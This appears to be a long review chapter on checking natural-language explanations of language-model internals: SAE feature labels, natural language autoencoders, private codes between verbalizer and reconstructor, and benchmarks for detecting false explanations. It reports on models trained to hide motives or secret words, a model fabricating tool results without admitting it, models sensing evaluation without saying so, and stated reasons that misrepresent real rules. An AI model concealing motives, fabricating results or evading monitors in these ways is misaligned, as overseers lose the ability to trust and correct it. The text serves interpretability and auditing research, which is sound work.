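*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of GPT-5 agents to test and revise descriptions of a feature. The agents start with four possible descriptions and write a text to test each one. Depending on how strongly the feature activates, they accept, reject or revise the description, or try another text. Neuronpedia, a public database of such descriptions, labelled one feature in Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature did not activate when the agents tried "won't" and "don't", so they narrowed the description to "can't".

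Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on three models, at four layers each. In all 12 comparisons, texts written from SAGE's descriptions activated the feature more often. In the best case, the rate rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.67 with SAGE. SAGE has an advantage on this measure because it chooses descriptions by running almost the same test. Its improvement was smaller at predicting activations on other texts, where it scored 0.65–0.83 and Neuronpedia's method scored 0.52–0.70, and in one comparison it did not improve at all. Each comparison covered only ten features.

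*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds matched controls. For each description, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. The second set would catch the overly broad label for "stop". The agent scores the description on seven measures and revises it up to four times. If two quite different descriptions do equally well, the agent reports both and warns that the feature may have more than one meaning.

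A revised description performed best for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures overstate the benefit of revision because up to four revised descriptions competed with one original. With four revisions, a revised description would win 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. Individual cases are better evidence that revision can help. For example, one feature's original description mentioned technology and troubleshooting, but the feature responded to informal French, which all four revisions correctly identified.

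*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the test results to train the explainer. The explainer takes a feature's direction as input and writes several descriptions. Another model writes texts based on each description, and the researchers record the highest activation those texts produce. They then train the explainer to prefer the description with the highest activation over a plausible one that did clearly worse, and repeat the process once with the improved explainer.

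On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the trained model's descriptions activated the feature 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's descriptions and 38.9% for GPT-5's. The trained model also had a higher output score, 71.0% compared with 63.3% for both other models. Its input score of 77.3% was almost the same as GPT-5's 77.0%. In the deepest layers tested, its descriptions still did well on the input check but got worse on the output check, so training on activations didn't solve the problem of describing what a feature does.

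The reward also misses some errors because it counts only the highest activation. A description can earn full credit by naming one reliable trigger and omitting all the others, and it can include details that don't matter. GPT-5 described one feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text written to fit that description didn't activate it. The model from He and colleagues described the same feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text full of such titles activated it very strongly. That text can't show whether the titles matter, so the detector would also need a matched control, such as "She hates Mondays" in an ordinary conversation.

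### Scoring a feature without describing it

A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that researchers should judge SAEs without descriptions, because prompt wording and the choice of explainer affect the result. They also question the assumption that a feature is understandable only if someone can sum it up in a sentence.

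In their test, *intruder detection*, a person or a model sees five texts, four of which activate the feature, and picks the one that doesn't. On 56 features from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.84. The people were the researchers themselves, so others might find the task harder.

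Intruder detection can help an overseer decide what to do about a description that has already failed, but it can't flag a false description because it doesn't use descriptions at all. If people or models can easily spot the intruder but the description predicts activations badly, the feature has a recognizable pattern and the description should be rewritten. If they can't spot the intruder either, a new description probably won't help, and the overseer should stop relying on the feature's label. Programmers rarely face that second case, because a reader can work out what even badly documented code does.

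## Reconstructing an activation from its explanation

A description of a neuron has to predict only one number at each token, while an explanation of a model's whole internal state at that token, its activation, has to account for thousands. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) handles this with a second model, which reads the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation from it. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the explanation must contain a good deal of information about it, but it isn't necessarily true.

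### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the target model, which is the model they want to explain. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. One round trip has three steps:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.
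2. They insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, where a token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs an estimate ĥ.

Training tries to make the average squared distance between the two activations as small as possible:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

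FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore begin with a *warm start*, in which Claude reads snippets of text, without seeing the activations, and lists its guesses about what a language model would be representing at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning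 then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to good reconstructions and penalizes it for moving too far from the style of the warm start.

Clover and Documentary also test a description by rebuilding the code it describes. But they use a general-purpose model, which interprets the description in its ordinary sense. An NLA's reconstructor is trained together with the verbalizer, so it can learn to interpret words in any way that lowers the reconstruction error.

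### Findings from audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate odd behavior by Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and checked what they found by other methods.

| Behavior | What the explanations suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka | It still answered in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". The researchers later found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers |
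| The model gave the right answer to an arithmetic problem, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492 | It had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and reported that | An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, also showed an earlier answer outweighing the tool's |
| The model ended the carrot couplet, mentioned earlier, with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme by the end of the first line | Changing the planned word inside the model changed the rhyme about half the time |

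For the last check, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation and also replaced related words such as "carrot". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, a technique called *steering*. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house".

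They also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor with an NLA could discover the motive without access to the training data, whereas SAE features didn't reliably help. However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks the auditor found. It also read a layer where earlier work had located a feature for the motive, and explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention the motive at all. Someone auditing an ordinary model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

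These cases show that NLA explanations can suggest true hypotheses that people might not have thought of. The researchers picked the cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often such hypotheses are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations for themes and confirm anything important by other means.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which an NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations well without learning to produce true ones, which suggests that reconstruction does not depend on truth. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. For one of them, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start descriptions false. A claim counted as plausible if a judge model found it true of the text.

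| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims remained implausible, the NLA with the false start came to reconstruct activations almost as well as the other NLA. The other NLA's claims also became less plausible as its reconstruction improved.

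There are two likely reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate them. First, a few true words may provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, false claims can carry information if they vary with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always mentions boats when the text is about dogs, the reconstructor can learn that "boats" means dogs.

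Training does remove some irrelevant text. In another run, every warm-start description ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 training iterations. It was the same for every activation, so it used some of the limited space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that changes with the activation can help the reconstructor, so it can survive training.

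Denamganaï proves that the problem applies to any reconstruction score. Let σ be a rule that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. Suppose a new verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and a new reconstructor undoes the swap before reading. The output is then the same as before:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

Here AR is the original reconstructor. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but anyone who reads the new explanations will think the model is planning to write about a mouse. So even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs swap meanings like this, and in practice, explanations with higher scores could still tend to be true more often.

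Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. A code that consistently used "rabbit" to mean something else could still pass this test if the reconstructor gave "lapin" the same swapped meaning.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

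Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether an explanation picks out the right activation. They imagine an explanation with two claims. The first is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second describes what the state does, which is what an overseer wants to know. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that it changed the rebuilt activation.

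Such words sometimes matter, since changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed both the rebuilt activation and the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that a word can raise the score by pointing to the right region of activation space, even if it misdescribes what the state does there. The evidence about the state's role came from steering the model and reading its output.

Denamganaï tested a version of this distinction on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma 3 12B. For each one, a language model wrote a short, true account of some aspect of the conversation. It then wrote false rivals by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another model, acting as the judge, had to pick the true account using either the transcript or the NLA's explanation. The judge might do better than chance just by noticing which account sounds most natural, so Denamganaï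 also measured its score with evidence from the wrong conversation, and calculated

gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence).

For example, if the judge ranks the true account above 60% of its rivals with the wrong evidence and above 70% with the right evidence, the gain is 25%.

The judge's gain was 92–100% with the transcript, but with the explanation it was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The explanations did identify the conversation, since the gains for Qwen were 58–74% when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. An overseer could therefore use an explanation to learn roughly what a model was reading, but would often miss a false account of the details. Two other tools for reading activations did little better against the false rivals. The test was fairly easy, because the transcript settled every disputed claim.

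### Specificity, deletion and recurrence

An overseer needs to know which claims in an explanation to trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for clues by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text.

The most useful clue to whether a claim was accurate was how specific it was. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer correctly identified the Joseon dynasty but cited a historical source that did not appear in the text. The false claims were usually related to the text, which makes them harder to spot.

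The second clue came from deleting one claim at a time and rebuilding the activation. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, so the reconstructor seemed to rely more on true claims. But among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the test measures closeness instead of truth. If an explanation names the wrong king from the right dynasty, it still points the reconstructor in roughly the right direction. Deleting true claims increases the error most because they are usually the closest. The differences were also noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

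The third clue was repetition. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim in the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The effect of specificity may explain part of this, since a theme lasts for more tokens than a detail. The verbalizer can also repeat a mistake across similar activations, so recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

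### Flipping one claim

Deleting a claim also makes the explanation shorter, which may affect the reconstruction. Dingeto instead changes the claim to a different one, such as a different name, and leaves the rest alone. He first adjusts the reconstruction score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

r(z) = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f)

The cosine measures how closely the two activations point in the same direction, and f is its average for mismatched pairs. The effect of flipping claim c is then

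Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped).

A claim is *grounded* if Δr is above a threshold, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

Dingeto applied this to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of its score, while masking the content words preserved only 4%. The reconstructor evidently relied on the explanation's general meaning and very little on any single fact.

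The true share of grounded claims is probably higher than 2%, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, reconstruction recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If flipping misses specific claims at the same rate, about 7.5% would be grounded. This estimate is rough because the control tested a topic rather than specific claims. Even at 7.5%, the score would not support most claims.

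The edits also have to change only the intended claim. One model Dingeto tried did this 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. He switched to a model that made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation. Probes recovered them with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general meaning. If they weren't there, a verbalizer that has learned to write in detail has to invent details, and because the reconstructor ignores most of them, training does little to discourage this.

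### Wording that only the trained pair understands

Groundedness doesn't make a claim true either. To study this, Dingeto trained small models on stories made from a template, so he knew every fact in them. He recorded the activation partway through each story, before the model had read about the character's activity or the ending. The table shows the claims two NLAs made about one story. One NLA explained an ordinary model, and the other explained a model trained with RECAP, Dingeto's remedy.

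| Fact in the story | Ordinary model | Δr | Model trained with RECAP | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name: Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place: forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object: compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Activity, not yet read: juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending, not yet read: bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

For the ordinary model, the explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94. All three of its grounded claims were false, and its one true claim wasn't grounded. A detector that treated grounded claims as true would have been wrong every time. The word "paint" can't describe the activation, because the model hadn't reached that part of the story. The verbalizer and reconstructor were apparently using the word for something else. Dingeto calls this a *private code* and found such codes in all five of his standard training runs.

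Switching to a reconstructor that had never trained on the verbalizer's explanations could expose a code between the verbalizer and its usual reconstructor. For the facts where the pair used a code, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. This check is useful to an overseer because a claim that matters only with the usual reconstructor probably doesn't have its ordinary meaning.

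The evidence for private codes in larger NLAs is mixed. Denamganaï gave explanations from Qwen's NLA to the reconstructor from Gemma's, which separated true accounts from false ones no worse than Qwen's own reconstructor did. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's on some of the tests. Neither pair was good at the task, so private codes can't be the main reason that explanations fail to distinguish true accounts from false ones.

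### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it only learned to arrange its sentences in ways that scored better. RECAP changes the target model instead. During training, he attaches simple linear classifiers to one of its layers and has them predict chosen facts, such as whether certain words appeared recently in the text. The model's training loss becomes

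L = L_language + w·L_classifiers

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and w sets how much weight the classifiers get. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts where a linear classifier can read them. To check the result, Dingeto fits new probes that were not used in training.

In the template stories, the explanations from new NLAs for these models almost always gave the chosen facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared. The later events were still guesses, like "juggle" and "acorn" in the table, but the reconstruction no longer depended on them.

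The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, 44% of the words the verbalizer mentioned had actually appeared, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. The probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. The loss in language performance was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but became noticeable with 512.

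Dingeto then simulated an attempt to insert lies without lowering the reconstruction score much. He replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, each time choosing the word that lowered the score least. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random lie would cause. The probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.952, while for the ordinary model it did no better than chance. Editing the explanation can't defeat a probe that reads the activation, provided the activation contains the relevant fact in readable form.

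RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, and it helps only with the facts chosen in advance. For other words, the probe did no better than it did without RECAP. Dingeto's probe experiments also showed that the effect fades once the classifiers are removed, although using them at every tenth training step preserved most of it. A fact can also be readable without influencing what the model does. Changing the activation at the layer he studied barely affected the model's behavior.

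### Training for fewer false claims

Other researchers change how they train the NLA and leave the target model unchanged. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) first repeated the standard training on three open models. As the FVE rose, the share of claims that the text didn't support and the number of writing defects also rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count claims. Neither study found that better reconstruction made the explanations more accurate.

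Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, addresses the standard reward's failure to credit some useful explanations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the explanation narrows this to east or west. The average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so a reconstructor that has to make a single guess can do no better than before, and the verbalizer gets no credit. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between north and east, the explanation helps by ruling out north. The reward adds up this help over many levels of noise.

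The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | Anthropic's published NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA also produced fewer writing defects than standard training, and its explanations were about as useful for answering questions about the text. Their scores for predicting whether a model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification were slightly lower for Qwen and Apertus, by 2 and 4 points, and slightly higher for Gemma. Most of the claims still had no support in the text. The new reward does not directly favor true claims, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the runs make it hard to be sure what caused the improvement.

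A more direct approach is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude Opus 4.8 compare each explanation with the text and with four possible continuations of it. Claude gave the explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and the researchers added

β(s − 5)/4

to the verbalizer's reward. A score of 5 therefore changes nothing, and β sets how much accuracy counts. They chose a value that made it about as influential as reconstruction.

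When Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For a text about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard verbalizer wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained for accuracy wrote only that the event was probably at a university. They then trained for 500 iterations without the reward and a final 50 with it. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with only a small increase in vagueness.

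The brief version had one clear drawback. In a separate test, the researchers steered the target model with a concept unrelated to the text, and the explanations mentioned that concept less often after training with the accuracy reward. This may be a direct result of rewarding agreement with the text, since a concept present only in the activation looks made up to a judge given only the text. Yet finding such concepts is one of the main reasons to read activations.

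### Claims about the model's thinking

Nearly all these checks compare an explanation with the text the model was reading, but an overseer would rather know what the model believes or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their findings about accuracy, deletion and recurrence apply only to claims about the text. Bazzani and Mossing instructed their judge to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so those claims were neither rewarded nor penalized. RECAP needs known answers to train on, and no one has these for a model's real intentions. Šekrst and Geld suggest assuming that claims about the model's thinking are false at least as often as claims about the text. This is a sensible precaution, but no one has measured how often claims about the model's thinking are false.

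A few tests have known answers. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If the model chose the marked answer but answered correctly without the square, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, it was just mistaken. A judge then read the NLA's explanation and estimated which had happened. This tests a claim about the cause of the model's answer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

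The judge's performance improved only during the first 100 iterations of NLA training, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results suggest a different reason, at least for two other models. In a similar test, a probe could tell from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information. If that is typical, an overseer who knows what to look for should train a probe, and shouldn't be reassured when an explanation doesn't mention it.

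Longer training can make explanations less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, the explanations became worse at naming the method the model had used to solve a math problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Space in an explanation is limited, and naming the method may help reconstruction less than including other facts.

They also tested whether explanations reveal that a model is making something up. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some of the explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge wrongly reported an invention in only about 1% of honest transcripts, so a positive result is informative. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs. Even when an explanation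 correctly describes a result as invented, the test can't show that the model knew it was being dishonest.

Planted secrets provide another known answer. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. An overseer could use this method after fine-tuning, when both versions are available. But a single hidden word is much easier to recognize in an explanation than a motive, and Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that success with planted behavior may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

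No known answer exists for whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the suspicion stronger or weaker. They counted the model as aware in a transcript if the explanation at any of 50 random tokens referred to an evaluation. This happened in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% for 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering the model toward or away from awareness changed the rate in the expected direction.

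Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show some internal state that differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the state must be a belief about being tested. A state that tracked only how artificial the prompt looked, or whether it was formatted like a benchmark, could differ in the same way. The distinction matters to an overseer because a model that believes it is being tested may have a reason to behave differently, while noticing odd formatting may not change its behavior.

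They propose testing such claims by editing the part of an explanation that says what a state does. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the overseer should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the overseer can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already done something similar with a prompt that rewarded even numbers when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steering with the difference made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often.

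Šekrst and Geld's objection to that experiment also applies to their own proposal. The difference between the two rebuilt activations may carry the content of the edit into the model, which then responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalized. Passing the test would show that the activation can influence the model's choice, but the explanation could still be wrong in describing the activation as a belief.

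## Measuring whether a detector works

To calculate a detector's precision or recall, researchers need to know which explanations in the test were false. A programmer can usually find this out for code by reading it, but explanations of a trained model have to be labeled some other way. The labeling method researchers choose affects which mistakes the test can reveal.

### Where the labels come from

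| Source of labels | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections in project histories | A developer rewrites a comment after changing a method | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Planted errors | A language model puts the wrong file name in a commit message | Mistakes subtler than the planted ones |
| Human annotation | Raters mark the images that contain a lizard | Errors that people can't see, and concepts too rare to label reliably |
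| Artifacts built with known logic | Researchers train a model to follow a rule they chose | The complexity of models that nobody designed |

Panthaplackel and colleagues' dataset, CCIBench and the CASCADE dataset all take their labels from project histories. The main advantage of this approach is that people made the errors during ordinary work. But if a comment is false and nobody corrected it, it may be labeled as true, and a detector that flags it may be marked wrong. Neuron labels have no comparable history because hardly anyone goes back to correct them.

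Planting errors, as in CodeFuse-CommitEval, produces as many labels as researchers want, but the errors may be too easy to detect, as Shi and colleagues' constructed ones were. An altered explanation may also contain an odd phrase that gives it away. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) avoids this second problem by altering the model instead. The researchers edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should then deny that Paris is the capital, but the explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is true only of the first. These labels are only as reliable as the edits, and in some tasks one explanation fits both copies.

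Human labels are expensive, and even a small error rate can make them unreliable when the concept is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that online raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If 10 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about nine and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. A majority vote of three independent raters would still wrongly mark about 460.

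The researchers use Bayes' rule to combine the votes, starting from a low probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1%, two yes votes out of three raise it to only 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. They also mostly show raters images that activate the neuron and that a cheap image-recognition model scores as likely to contain the concept, then reweight the results to correct for this selection. The two changes cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

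Although raters can recognize familiar things such as a lizard, Zhang and colleagues' participants couldn't recognize errors in explanations of a simulated agent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) instead takes its reference answers from experts, using six published studies of *circuits*, groups of components that carry out a task together. This is a higher standard, but a language model may have been trained on those studies and could repeat their conclusions without doing any experiments.

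### Functions and policies written for the test

If researchers build the artifact themselves, they don't have to guess its logic. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of this kind, contains more than 2,000 functions that imitate parts of a neural network. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An explainer can run each function on any input but can't read its code.

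To score a description, a language model reads it with three input-output examples, one from the function and two from other functions, and picks the example that fits the description. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. It often captured a function's general behavior but missed exceptions like the one for South America.

GPT-4 is out of date, but one of its results is still a useful warning about scoring. A GPT-4 agent described functions that change text, such as reversing a word. Its descriptions scored 0.82 on a test of whether a description fits a real example of the function better than two examples from other functions. When the agent had to write code for the same functions, only 23% of its programs gave exactly the right outputs. A loose description can easily pass the matching test, so the test would miss many of the errors that an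 overseer cares about.

A detector can be tested on policies whose logic is known. Zhang and colleagues wrote agents by hand and used the agents' programs to generate a correct explanation of every move automatically. The first version of the study, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, included an agent that always went north, so any explanation that cited its surroundings had to be wrong. But policies written by hand tend to be much simpler than learned ones.

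### Neural networks with known logic

Newer benchmarks put the known logic inside a neural network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks that other researchers had compiled from short programs and then retrained so that the weights looked more natural but each component kept its role. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the programs and described what each one does. For example, in a network that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", one component marks each "x" and another averages the marks.

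Agents based on four language models chose the right category for 67–79% of the components, but their written descriptions scored only 0.25–0.59 out of 1. The wrong descriptions would make good test cases for a detector, because an explainer made the mistakes naturally and the program shows the correct answer. The networks are tiny, though, with an average of two components to explain.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, control the model's explanation as well as its logic. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions using a decision tree that depends on one to four of the ten facts in each input. They also trained some copies to state their real rule and others to state a false one, while the rest learned only to decide. In one scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its real rule might depend on weak oversight, disabled logging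 and high risk, while its stated reason is that the user was unauthorized and had a low trust score.

Another model was given ten of a copy's decisions and predicted the rest. When the copy's explanations were truthful, reading them worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. When they were false or missing, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact raised accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features gave no reliable benefit.

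*Pando* therefore provides both true and false explanations of trained models. But the false ones never mention any fact that the real rule uses. An explanation that gets two facts right and one wrong would be a harder and probably more realistic test. The copies only had to follow their trees on a little over 95% of validation examples, so even a "true" explanation can be wrong about some decisions.

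*AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Its developers warn that narrow fine-tuning may make such behavior easier to find than behavior that emerges in ordinary training. The planted behavior is also sometimes weaker than documented. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 13 AuditBench models checked, only seven showed their documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Researchers who trusted the documentation of the other six might count a detector's correct flags as false alarms.

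### Checking the score with damaged labels

Even with correct labels, a score is of little use if it hardly changes when an explanation gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues, who gave the pet neuron example, tested 18 scores by damaging correct descriptions in two ways. The *missing labels test* removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit the description, much as if "pet" had become "dog". The *extra labels test* adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, much as if "pet" had become "animal". A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often some common scores did so for real neurons.

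| Score | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half the inputs strongly activating | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five scores clearly passed both tests, including F1 and correlation over all inputs. Most of the others failed because neurons rarely activate. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 out of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the images that fit don't activate the neuron, yet balanced accuracy is

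(10/10 + 9,980/9,990)/2 ≈ 0.9995.

That is almost the same as the perfect score of 1, whereas F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

Correlation also fails if half of the inputs are strongly activating ones, as in OpenAI's simulation scores. Tests that use only generated inputs have the opposite problem and tend to favor descriptions that are too narrow, because the generated inputs never include everything that activates the neuron.

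Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The researchers also compared scores on neurons whose meaning they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and found that correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones.

### Random networks and random features

An accurate label can mislead an overseer about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on their activations and had another language model label the features. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the randomized version had fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained version. In a control where each token had a new random representation every time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

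The labels could still be accurate, because features of the random networks often responded to only one or a few tokens, and a label that names those tokens is correct. A random network still carries information about the words in its input, so a feature can have an accurate label without reflecting anything the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained model and restricted the SAE, forcing each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. The restricted SAE's labels scored 0.87 for predicting activations, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The restricted SAE did as well as the ordinary one in a test of editing facts (0.73 and 0.72).

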